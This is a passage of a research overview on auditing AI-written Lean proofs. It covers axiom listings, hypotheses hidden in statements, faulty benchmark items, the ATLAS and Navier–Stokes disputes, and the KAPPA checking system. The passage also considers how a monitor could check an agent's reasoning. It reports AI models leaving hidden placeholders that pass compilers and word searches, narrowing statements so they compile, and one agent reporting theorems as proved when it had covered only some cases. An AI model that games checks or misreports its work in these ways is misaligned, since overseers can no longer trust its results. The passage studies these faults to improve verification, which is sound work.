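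Sometimes an assumption fails and nobody reports it. If a team changes the destination of a trip, a saved train recommendation becomes useless even if nobody says so. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rejoin a team after an absence. In its system, a language model looks for events that might undermine each of the agent's saved notes, and a second step verifies each suspected conflict. On cases with no explicit correction, TRACE scored 52%, 89% and 54% with three different models, against 30%, 70% and 27% for the best alternative in the main comparison. With two of the three models, it still failed to reject outdated information about half the time. The paper did not test a version given the true links between events and notes, so its results don't show how many of these failures came from missing a link.

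CUPMem, a system that updates its notes whenever new information arrives, scored 81% on a subset of these cases, compared with TRACE's 59%, but it used about four times as much text. TRACE brought no consistent benefit when users stated replacements explicitly.

False links do much less harm than missing ones. When Wang and colleagues added false links equal to 20% of the number of real ones, the agent made more unnecessary checks but did not publish more failing objects. A developer who has to choose should therefore let the model record doubtful links. A cruder method needs no links and discards every earlier pass whenever anything fails. In the experiment with links stated at different times, this method let through none of the 451 failing dependents, compared with 41 for Tether, but required about 40% more checks. It also works only if someone notices the failure.

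Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should still verify everything when even one mistake would be unacceptable. The backup agent should therefore run another test restore on Friday, just before the deletion, even if Monday's note still looks valid.

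## Audits of machine-checked proofs written by AI

Most errors by agents that kept notes came from a missing link between a conclusion and its grounds. A Lean proof cannot have that fault, because the kernel accepts a theorem only if it can trace every step back to definitions, earlier theorems and axioms, so Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. In 2026 AI systems wrote formal proofs much faster than people could read them, and mathematicians started auditing the results. Most of the problems they found were in the statements of theorems, which the list of axioms does not cover.

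### Three ways to assume that the backup is complete

A Lean user can write an assumption into a theorem's own statement as a hypothesis, declare it as an axiom, or leave a placeholder where its proof should be. Here is the backup argument in each form:

```
opaque B : Prop   -- the backup is complete
opaque R : Prop   -- the company can restore every record
opaque S : Prop   -- deleting the old copies is safe

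-- B as a hypothesis
theorem safe_hyp (f : B → R) (g : R → S) (b : B) : S := g (f b)

-- B as an axiom
axiom backup_complete : B
theorem safe_axiom (f : B → R) (g : R → S) : S := g (f backup_complete)

-- B with a placeholder for its proof
theorem backup_checked : B := sorry
theorem safe_sorry (f : B → R) (g : R → S) : S := g (f backup_checked)
```

The first three lines introduce statements about which Lean knows nothing. In each theorem, `f` and `g` are the links "if B then R" and "if R then S", and the proof applies one after the other. The command `#print axioms` then gives these results:

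| Theorem | What Lean prints |
|---|---|
| `safe_hyp` | does not depend on any axioms |
| `safe_axiom` | depends on axioms: [backup_complete] |
| `safe_sorry` | depends on axioms: [sorryAx] |

The empty list for `safe_hyp` is correct because the theorem states only a conditional conclusion. Anyone who uses it to get S has to supply a proof of B. The statement of `safe_axiom` omits the condition B, but its list names the assumption. A program could turn that list into a report such as "deletion is safe, assuming backup_complete".

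Lean implements `sorry` as a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which proves any statement. The axiom list for `safe_sorry` therefore shows that something is missing but not what. Someone who has to leave a gap can help readers more by declaring an axiom with a descriptive name.

The gap in the proof of `safe_sorry` is in another theorem that it uses, so the word "sorry" does not appear in the proof itself. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, the axiom listing covers everything a theorem relies on, directly or indirectly. But *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the same reference, warns that the check marks in Lean's editor appear even when a theorem depends on an unfinished one, so the editor would mark `safe_sorry` as proved.

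Most substantial proofs depend on some or all of Lean's three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets users treat related objects as one object, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known to be non-empty. Dependence on any other axiom is a reason to investigate.

### What the listing leaves out

The main limitation of Lean's axiom list is that it omits a theorem's hypotheses. In an exchange in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), the record of Lean users' online forum, Yakov Pechersky posted a lemma that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes 3 = 4. Lean accepted it and listed no axioms. This is correct behavior, because "if 1 = 2 then 3 = 4" is true. But an AI system that cannot prove the hard part of a theorem could make it a hypothesis and still get a clean list. The links `f` and `g` in the backup theorems are also hypotheses,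 so they appear in none of the three lists.

Reading the theorem's full statement reveals its hypotheses but not the meaning of the words in it. Suppose the agent had defined B differently:

```
opaque JobFinished : Prop
def B : Prop := JobFinished
axiom log_entry : JobFinished
```

The log entry now proves B directly, and the listing for S would show only `log_entry`. The assumption that a finished job leaves a complete backup is hidden in a definition, and an auditor would have to read that definition and know something about backups to find it.

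*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the current Lean Language Reference, states that Lean cannot establish whether a proved statement is the intended one. It groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with proofs that might be deliberately misleading, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone first writes the intended theorem in a trusted "challenge" file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the computer. Comparator also rechecks the proof and tests whether the proof establishes the theorem in the challenge file.

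This would catch an added hypothesis or a changed definition, as long as the challenge file is right. Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive have suggested that challenge files should import nothing beyond Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so that everyone has a clear target. Claims about backups have no equivalent library of expert-reviewed definitions.

### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard responded in November with four questions to ask about such code, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes together:

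1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Programs can do most of the work on the last three, although even compiling a proof can be difficult. Buzzard recounts in the Xena post that Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used up all the memory on Buzzard's own machine. Buzzard couldn't check anything until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

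A person usually has to answer the first question. Of about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counted around 38, or 13%, in which the code contains no statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said otherwise. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that corollary impressive in its own right. Still, someone who heard that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" would probably assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

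An axiom listing would not reveal this mismatch, because every formal theorem may be true and fully proved. The error would occur when a reader took a certificate for one statement as covering another. If an agent proves that the backup job finished and reports that deletion is safe, a monitor could make the same mistake by treating a certificate for the first claim as covering the second.

Buzzard also notes that most of these tests have not yet been done for the OpenAI papers, and sees no reason to expect failures. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

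### Statements that take thousands of lines to read

A Lean expert can normally compare a formal statement with an informal one quickly if Mathlib already defines the terms, but some theorems need concepts that Mathlib lacks. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, uses over 10,000 lines of new code just to state the problem.

A system built by the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

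Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had left out one of the sporadic groups, the theorem would be false and no proof would compile, as with the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. But if a definition were so loose that it added extra groups to the list, the theorem would still be true, because every finite simple group would still be on the list.

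If a translator defines "safe" too strictly in a proof about servers, the proof will probably fail and someone will investigate. But if the translator defines "safe" as "the delete command runs without an error", the proof will succeed even if the deletion is unsafe.

### What Lean itself takes for granted

A theorem with an empty axiom list still depends on Lean's logic being consistent and on the kernel applying that logic correctly. Hales addresses the first point by citing a 1997 paper by Werner, who showed how to encode standard set theory in a type theory like Lean's. Set theory can also encode a version of that type theory if it includes certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction in that version would therefore also be a contradiction in this slightly extended set theory, which would greatly surprise most mathematicians.

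The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a fix for a kernel bug that could let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Lean has since added four independent kernels for rechecking proofs. Claude wrote one of these kernels and proved it consistent under close human supervision. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it.

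These risks are small compared with the risk of a wrong statement. Rechecking a proof with several kernels reduces them further, but it does not detect a wrong statement.

### Faulty statements in benchmarks

Benchmarks for theorem-proving models have the same weakness. Each problem comes with a Lean statement that someone translated from ordinary mathematics, and a model scores a point if the kernel accepts its proof. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total.

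The checkers are programs that look for suspicious patterns and try to prove that each one is harmless. For example, Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so when a checker finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor is never zero and raises a warning only if it fails. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 had a mechanical certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the hypotheses. The rest, more than nine-tenths of the total, were warnings that needed further judgement, which matters to anyone building a monitor. These numbers are not error rates, because many versions contain copies of the same problems.

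One certified kind of fault is a hypothesis that nothing can satisfy. An earlier version of a problem in the benchmark CombiBench described N as the smallest period of a repeating sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But its definition made 0 a period of every sequence, so the hypotheses contradicted each other. A model could then prove the conclusion without doing any of the intended mathematics. The axiom listing would show no problem, because the contradiction is in the hypotheses.

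Another problem had two faults. Its informal version defined *u* as *y* − 2*x*, but the Lean version let *u* be any whole number, which made the statement false. Two variables were also swapped in the informal version's formula, so even a perfect translation would have been wrong.

Missing hypotheses are hard to judge. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' leading example is a textbook exercise about a linear map T from a vector space V. The exercise asks for a subspace U of V that meets the null space of T only at zero and that T maps onto its whole range. The textbook requires V to be finite-dimensional, and the Lean version omits this condition. The theorem is true without it, though Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it essential. Lean accepts the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space can serve as U. Dropping the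 condition therefore only made the theorem more general. Even experts in formal proof can misjudge which assumptions a theorem needs, and a monitor that reads ordinary prose will face harder cases.

Such faults can raise or lower scores. Models get undeserved credit when a statement is contradictory or weakened, and they lose points when it is false and therefore can't be proved.

### Placeholders that a word search missed

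Listing the axioms a proof depends on is sometimes the right way to audit it. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested proving models on 659 problems from a university competition. Their software compiled each proof and searched it for the word "sorry". They then examined the axioms behind every proof that passed.

Some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B depended on `sorryAx`, even though they compiled and the word "sorry" was not found in them. The model was known to often use `apply?`, a search command that could leave a hidden placeholder without the usual warning in older versions of Lean. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

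| Attempts allowed per problem | Proofs removed, independent attempts | Proofs removed, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Vamshi and Yang explicitly decline to conclude from these counts that the guided search led the model towards the loophole, even though the search used compilation as its reward. They do establish that a proof can pass both a compiler and a word search and still contain a gap. Looking for the word "suppose" in a reasoning trace is a similar kind of check, and prose has no equivalent of `#print axioms` to use when that check misses an assumption.

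### Textbook translations that compiled

When a model writes the formal statements as well as the proofs, it can make the whole project compile by choosing easier statements. The best-known dispute concerns ATLAS, in which researchers at Meta used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Hales lists it among the milestones of autoformalization.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) collects comments from several Lean users who read the code and were much less impressed. Jack McCarthy looked at one book for which the project reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry material and concluded that the project had succeeded only on results already in Mathlib.

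These are individual experts' judgements of particular books, so they do not provide a failure rate for ATLAS or for autoformalization in general. The project relied mostly on other AI models to check whether its translations were faithful. If the critics are right, those models approved many bad translations. The same could happen to a monitor that has one model translate an agent's reasoning into logic and another approve the translation.

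### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Even if a formal theorem is stated correctly, its machine-checked proof may differ from the proof that people read. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a written paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but they object that it does not check the written argument.

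Autoformalization can mean either of two tasks. In one, the theorem's statement is already in Lean, and the model uses a written proof as a guide to find any Lean proof that compiles. In the other, the model has to translate every definition, lemma and step of a text without changing its meaning. Success at the first task shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof may still be wrong.

In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra received an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model found the right factors and returned a valid proof. The Lean code correctly proves the theorem, but the user's proof is still wrong.

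In OpenAI's work they found two places where the paper and the code differ. The first is a lemma about a function *F* on a two-dimensional surface, and about the function *N*⁻¹*F* that results from undoing a derivative *N* in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of *N*⁻¹*F* by the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*:

‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ in C^*m* ≤ *C* · ‖*F*‖ in C^(*m*+4)

The corresponding Lean results are weaker than the paper's because they need *m* + 5 derivatives of *F* instead of *m* + 4. The paper splits *F* into waves of different frequencies *k*. If *F* has *m* + 4 derivatives, the wave at frequency *k* shrinks at least as fast as |*k*|^−(*m*+4). Undoing *N* can multiply it by about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by |*k*|^*m*, which leaves |*k*|⁻³. In two dimensions the sum of these terms is finite, so the paper's bound holds. The Lean proof uses a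 cruder estimate in which the terms shrink like |*k*|⁻⁴, so it needs one more derivative. This difference is not evidence of an error in the paper.

The second, more substantial difference is in the bound on a quantity involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean bound includes an extra term that depends on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place. To prove its bound, the paper cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operators and another standard inequality.

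The two proofs of the same result therefore have different dependency sets. Lean's record covers only the formal proof, so it cannot be used to check whether the paper applied the published theorem correctly. Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the written proof is correct, and the theorem it cites is standard.

GPT-6 Astra helped the researchers document both differences. They told the model they were concerned about a mistranslation and asked it to point out any it could find. That wording encourages the model to agree, but the researchers also compared the paper and code by hand, and the differences are specific enough for others to check. They examined only two examples closely, so the study does not show how much of the paper the Lean proof follows.

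### When the written argument matters

OpenAI describes its code repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" the papers. The mismatches do not contradict this description if it means only that Lean has checked the main theorems, but they do if "results" includes the lemmas, some of which differ from their Lean versions.

Buzzard's first question concerns only whether the theorem's statement matches the paper's, so a repository could pass all four tests with an entirely different proof. Passing them is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues reply that mathematicians usually want a proof for its ideas, and that a wrong written proof could mislead readers who trust it because it comes with Lean code. They also worry that future models will learn from such texts.

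In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this belief as basically an appeal to authority and a poor substitute for working through the argument. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Neither piece argues that the Lean proofs are wrong.

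Whether a monitor should accept a repaired proof depends on what the check is for. Suppose an agent argues that deletion is safe because the backup is complete, which it hasn't checked. A translator formalizing this argument might notice records of a tested second server and use those instead to prove that deletion is safe. The user can then safely delete the old copies. But the agent's own argument still rests on an open assumption, and next time there may be no second server. If the monitor is meant to find out whether the agent reasons reliably, a repaired proof hides the mistake the monitor should report.

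A translator that keeps revising until something compiles can succeed by repairing the argument. A developer can reduce this problem by requiring the translator to translate each written step separately and report the first one that fails, though somebody still has to check each step's translation.

### Can a translator always be faithful?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate all mathematics faithfully. Their example is a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials. For the polynomial *p* with number *e*, the book defines *n*ₑ as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, ..., *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r*ₑ = 1/(*n*ₑ + 1) and states that (*r*ₑ + 1)² = *r*ₑ² + 2*r*ₑ + 1.

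The algebra is trivial, but the remark assumes that *n*ₑ exists. It does not exist for the polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, because *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 is always a solution. A Lean translation can easily hide this, because `sInf`, Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set, returns 0 if the set is empty. Then *n*ₑ is 0, *r*ₑ is 1, and the identity compiles. The open assumption that *n*ₑ exists appears neither as a hypothesis nor in the axiom listing.

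Their theorem states that if the polynomials have at least nine variables besides *n*, no program can determine for every *e* whether *n*ₑ exists. The proof uses a known result that, for any computer program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input *n*. So *n*ₑ exists exactly when the encoded program runs forever on at least one input. Deciding this is impossible even with a hypothetical device that could determine whether any program stops on any particular input. A second theorem constructs similar definitions that are even harder to decide, with no limit on the difficulty.

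The theorems apply only to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a correct statement that none exists. A translator that may also reply "I can't tell" could be right every time it answers. Bastounis and colleagues expect a trustworthy translator to give that reply in many cases.

There is also a way to translate the remark without finding out whether *n*ₑ exists. With `Good n` meaning that the equation has no solution for *n*, the translator could write either of these:

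```
(∃ n, Good n) → (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1
(∃ n, Good n) ∧ (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1
```

The first line is a conditional conclusion, which makes the hidden assumption visible. The second is the claim that the number exists and that the identity holds, so it is false for *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* and no proof of it will compile. A simple program could produce either line for every polynomial on the list, because translating a claim does not require knowing whether it is true. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, can be stated in Lean although no one has proved it.

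Bastounis and colleagues would consider this answer incomplete, because they hold that a sentence about a number that does not exist has no faithful translation and that the translator should refuse to provide one. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such sentences are false or express no claim. The choice hardly matters for a safety check, because either way the reader learns that something still needs proof.

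A worst-case theorem is also a poor guide to ordinary cases. No program can determine for every program whether it stops, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. The faults in the benchmarks were mostly mundane, such as a forgotten condition or an unnoticed zero. A careful reader could have found them without solving an impossible problem, and the theorems do not predict how common such faults are.

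Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how mathematicians can use a leading AI model to verify their own papers. Authors are well placed to do this because they know what any ambiguous sentence was supposed to mean. A monitor could also ask an agent what it meant, but could not rely on an explanation given afterwards.

### Declaring unchecked judgements as axioms

Most of what an agent relies on will never have a mathematical proof, but Koomullil (2026), of the company Ascendr, proposes in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* that Lean's axiom listing can still be used. Lean checks the calculations and rules that surround a language model, and any judgement by a model or a person that Lean cannot check becomes an axiom with its own name. The listing then shows which unverified judgements a result depends on.

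Koomullil sorts the axioms into four tiers: Lean's standard axioms, mathematical results that nobody has yet proved in the system, assumptions about cryptography, and judgements by models or people. Only the last tier, which contains five axioms, has to remain permanently. One covers judgements about whether a document supports or contradicts a claim, and another covers splitting an answer into separate claims.

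Of 46 declarations that Lean audited, 17 depended on no axioms. The other 29 depended only on the standard axioms and assumptions that Koomullil had declared, and none contained a placeholder. The 17 declarations with no axioms could still depend on a model's output, because the design passes some of that output to Lean as inputs to a theorem, and the listing does not show inputs. Similarly, `safe_hyp` has an empty list but needs a proof of B.

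The part closest to the backup example checks an agent's actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. Lean checks that these fit together over a sequence of actions, and the resulting certificate uses no axioms. In a test on a sandboxed file system, the checker blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The checker did not block any of the legitimate deletions and similar actions.

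The checker missed its author's target of 95%. A third of the unsafe actions got through because the preconditions did not cover them. The logs did show which conditions needed extending, which is more useful than an unexplained failure. But proving that an action meets its preconditions does little to show that the action is safe if nobody included a necessary condition, such as "the backup is complete".

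A developer who adopts this approach has to decide whether to write each assumption as an axiom or a hypothesis. An axiom is easy to see in the listing, but it applies everywhere in the program and no later step can discharge it. A hypothesis can be discharged and applies only where it is written, but readers have to look for it in the statement. A hypothesis is the natural choice for a temporary supposition, while an axiom suits a judgement that the whole system relies on.

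Axioms can also contradict each other, and Lean has no general way to check whether new ones are consistent. For example, a developer might declare two models' judgements as axioms, one that nobody has changed the records and the other that the morning import changed them. If a proof uses both, Lean's list of axioms for that proof will include them with no warning that they conflict.

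## Blind checks of published papers and the record of one large formalization

Mathematicians rarely prove everything a paper uses. They cite older theorems, call some facts well known and leave routine steps to the reader, so anyone who translates the paper into Lean has to decide how to record the unproved assumptions. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) tests a system for doing this on papers with known errors, to count the errors it misses. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the working history of one very large proof, in which AI agents often finished a lemma by moving an assumption elsewhere.

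### Cited results as axioms or as hypotheses

*MerLean* (Ren, Li and Qi, 2026) used an agent to translate three papers on quantum computing into Lean. The agent gets up to 30 attempts to make each statement compile, and if it is still stuck, it declares the steps that block it as axioms. One paper needed axioms for 4 of its 44 statements (9.1%). Some of these axioms cover well-known theorems that the paper cites without proof, but others cover much smaller steps. One is the algebraic fact that the product of two cycles is a cycle. The comment above it in the code gives a one-line proof, but the agent declared it as an axiom because Mathlib's definitions made that line hard to carry out in Lean. Such an axiom shows that the agent got stuck, but not whether the step was mathematically deep or just awkward to formalize.

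An axiom that the agent can't eliminate can still be a useful warning of a gap in the source. One lemma in an unpublished manuscript kept needing an axiom, and the researchers found that a definition lacked a constraint the author had taken for granted. After the author added it, the agent produced a complete proof.

Ren and colleagues also print a theorem, which they describe as fully proved, that the smallest set of faults that can corrupt a quantum computation without detection has size exactly *d*. But the Lean version assumes that an undetected set of size *d* exists, which is half of the conclusion. It also assumes that every undetected set falls under a case that the proof can handle. The theorem as printed is therefore conditional, though the rest of the library may prove both hypotheses.

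Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, allow fewer axioms. Their system, Theo, may declare an axiom only for a result that the paper cites from earlier published work, and a judge model compares the axiom with the cited result. They used Theo on the main theorems of seven papers. Two papers needed only Lean's standard axioms, and the other five needed one to three more. The researchers interpret the number of additional axioms as a measure of how self-contained each paper is.

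One axiom was an exception to the rule. Theo found a counterexample to a lemma in a combinatorics paper, which left a later bound in the paper without a valid proof. The bound may well be true, but Theo could not prove it and declared it an axiom. In a list of axioms, it would look much like a classical textbook theorem, although readers could look up a proof of the theorem but not of the bound.

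KAPPA, She and Wang's system, never declares axioms. Anything a proof takes from elsewhere becomes a named hypothesis of the theorem that uses it, with a label for its origin. The labels distinguish results the paper cites, facts it asserts without proof, facts it uses but never states, claims from the paper's own results that have a problem, standard facts that Mathlib lacks, and earlier results that KAPPA has not proved yet. Lean's axiom listing leaves out hypotheses, so KAPPA lists them with its own program and uses the axiom listing only to confirm that the proof depends on no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

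### How KAPPA checks a result

KAPPA takes each numbered result in a paper through these steps:

1. A drafting agent writes the theorem in Lean and turns each step of the paper's proof into a separate claim.
2. A reviewing agent compares the draft with the paper, including its hypotheses, its constants and the order of "for all" and "there exists". If the draft passes, software records a fingerprint of every declaration, a short code that changes if anyone later edits the statement.
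3. A proving agent follows the paper's own argument. Where the paper gives no valid reason for a step, the agent leaves a gap and goes on to the next step.
4. An auditing agent recompiles everything, compares the fingerprints and runs a program that lists the axioms, placeholders and hypotheses behind the proof.
5. If a step seems wrong, another agent investigates, preferably by building a counterexample in Lean. KAPPA records the problem only after a second agent has confirmed it.

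The third step prevents the proving agent from repairing a bad argument by finding a different one, as GPT-6 Astra did with the faulty polynomial proof. Each result then receives one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified unconditionally | Lean has checked the whole argument, and it needs no outside input |
| Verified conditionally | Lean has checked the argument, which needs the named hypotheses |
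| Issue recorded | The paper's statement or proof has a confirmed problem |
| Unfinished | KAPPA reached no conclusion, and it gives the reason |

A conditional verdict is a conditional conclusion in the sense used so far. It stays conditional even if a person later checks the hypotheses, because KAPPA records those checks separately.

A theorem's statement may still include a hypothesis after the step that needed it has been removed from the proof, just as an agent may state a condition that its conclusion doesn't need. KAPPA therefore traces which hypotheses each proof uses, and it lists an outside result as a condition only if one of those hypotheses mentions it. This makes the list exact for that proof, though another proof of the same theorem might need less.

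### One paper, checked twice

She and Wang wrote a short test paper about estimating an unknown number θ, which is not zero, from a single noisy measurement X. The estimate is *c*X, where *c* is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the measurement towards zero. If the noise has variance σ², the average squared error is

R(*c*) = *c*²σ² + (1 − *c*)²θ²

The best choice of *c* gives an error of ρ = θ²σ²/(θ² + σ²). Lemma 2.2 bounds ρ by the smaller of θ² and σ². This bound is correct because ρ equals each of them multiplied by a fraction less than 1. But the printed proof uses the false claim that the harmonic mean of two numbers is never larger than the smaller one, which would make ρ at most half the smaller of θ² and σ². If θ² = 1 and σ² = 3, then ρ = 3/4, which is more than 1/2.

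| Result | First check | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 2.1 | unconditional | unconditional |
| Lemma 2.2 | issue: the proof relies on a false claim | unconditional |
| Theorem 2.3 | conditional on Lemma 2.2 | unconditional |
| Corollary 2.4 | unconditional | unconditional |

Theorem 2.3 uses Lemma 2.2, so it inherited a condition. Corollary 2.4 also cites the lemma, and the drafting agent included the lemma as a hypothesis. The trace showed that the corollary's proof never used the lemma, so KAPPA did not list it as a condition. A checker that relied only on citations would have marked the corollary as conditional.

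She and Wang then corrected the proof of Lemma 2.2 without changing its statement. KAPPA reset the two lemmas whose proofs had changed and marked the other two results as waiting for a new check. Once Lemma 2.2 passed, Theorem 2.3 could use the proved lemma instead of the hypothesis, which made the theorem unconditional.

The revision took 23 minutes and cost $7.40, compared with 71 minutes and $9.85 for the first check. It should have cost less, but KAPPA redid both dependent results in full when they only needed recompiling. The new file for Lemma 2.2 no longer contained two definitions that only the faulty proof had needed, and KAPPA wrongly treated their removal as a change in the lemma's statement. The next version fixes this.

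### Planted errors

The shrinkage paper was one of four test papers that She and Wang wrote, which contain 19 results in all. Before each run they wrote down the verdict a correct check should give, along with any acceptable alternatives. The agents had no network access and could not open the answers. A program later searched all 11,341 tool calls in the transcripts of these runs and the runs on published papers, and found no attempt to open the answers.

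KAPPA's verdict matched the key or an allowed alternative for 17 of the 19 results. Both disagreements concern what counts as an assumption.

One was about a corollary that follows from a false lemma on sample variance. The verdict in the key was "verified conditionally", with the lemma as the condition, and the first audit gave the same verdict. But a later agent noticed that the corollary's own proof also contains the false claim that the variance is at most 1 (the observations 1 and −1 have variance 2). KAPPA therefore recorded an issue with the corollary itself. She and Wang agree that this was better than their key. An earlier trial run, however, had produced the key's verdict, so the outcome can vary between runs.

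The other involved a fact that the paper calls well known and does not prove. According to the key, KAPPA should have listed it as an unproved input, but an agent proved it using Mathlib, so the verdict was unconditional. The fact is true and Lean has checked it, so relying on the theorem would do no harm. Someone reviewing the paper's argument would still want to know that the paper gives no reason for the fact. She and Wang have since changed the rule so that KAPPA lists such facts even when it can prove them.

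### Known errors in published papers

She and Wang also chose three published statistics papers that their authors later corrected, and gave KAPPA the uncorrected versions. In all three, KAPPA found the error at the step identified in the correction.

The clearest example of an unchecked condition comes from a paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples. The paper presents one corollary, which covers a family of distributions with a parameter β greater than 2, as a direct consequence of an earlier theorem. That theorem has a condition on how fast a gradient may grow. KAPPA proved in Lean that the family violates this condition when β is between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.585) and meets it for larger β. The authors posted a correction with the same range in September 2026, seven years after publication.

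A paper on comparing forecasts measures evidence with a quantity whose average should be at most 1 if a certain hypothesis is true. The paper claims that this still holds when an analyst uses the data to decide when to stop. Its proof needs the average to be at most 1 *given everything known so far*, but an earlier result had established that bound only for the overall average. KAPPA built a counterexample from a single coin toss, in which the average is 5/4.

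The third paper's main theorem is true, but its proof is faulty. The proof drops a term that is never positive from a chain of inequalities, which gives an upper bound where a lower one is needed. KAPPA's suggested repair was shorter than the published correction. KAPPA also recorded issues with seven other results in the paper. Several lacked a condition, such as one ruling out a variable that always equals zero, and two theorems were false as stated. She and Wang confirmed all of these issues by hand, along with two extra problems in the forecasting paper, and found no false alarms.

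This is a much better record on false alarms than language models had when checking long proofs in ProofGrid, probably because KAPPA requires a second agent to confirm each problem and usually has Lean evidence for it. But She and Wang knew about the corrections when they chose the papers, and they picked papers that Mathlib could mostly express. For the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo paper, they also restricted the check to six results around the known error. The models may have seen the other two papers' corrections in training, but not this paper's, which appeared after their training data ended in June 2026.

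A named hypothesis can still be false. In the first draft of one proposition, the drafting agent wrote an outside input that was false as stated, so nothing could have satisfied the theorem's hypotheses. The reviewing agent rejected the draft before anyone tried to prove it. A related risk remains in one of the test papers, where a theorem covers every process with the properties of a "Brownian bridge", a kind of random curve. If no process could satisfy the Lean definition, the theorem would be true but would apply to nothing, so KAPPA's report lists the existence of such a process as something for a person to check.

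### The same task without the kit

In KAPPA, Claude Opus 5.5 did the reviewing and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 wrote most of the drafts and proofs. She and Wang also gave the three published papers directly to Opus 5.5, once as an agent that could run Lean and once as a chat with no tools.

| Out of 23 results | KAPPA | Direct agent | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Unconditional, with a Lean theorem that matches the paper | 15 | 12 | 0 |
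| Hidden input, narrowed statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

All three found the published errors, and they differ only slightly in how many results they classified correctly. The last row shows the largest gap, but it combines different faults. Of the chat's 13 verdicts in that row, 12 lacked Lean evidence, which the chat had no way to check, and one had a hidden input. Of the agent's six, three lacked Lean evidence and three had a hidden input or a narrowed statement. Hidden inputs and narrowed statements matter most here, and the agent had three, the chat one and the third system none. The chat's count means little because it rarely produced a formal statement to compare with the paper.

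The agent's three faults are still serious. It reported two theorems in the forecasting paper as proved, but its files covered only some of the cases, and its summary did not mention the restriction. She and Wang discovered this by reading every file. A third result silently assumed a fact that the paper asserts without proof. (Their table counts only two faulty verdicts for this paper, so the graders must have treated one of the three differently.)

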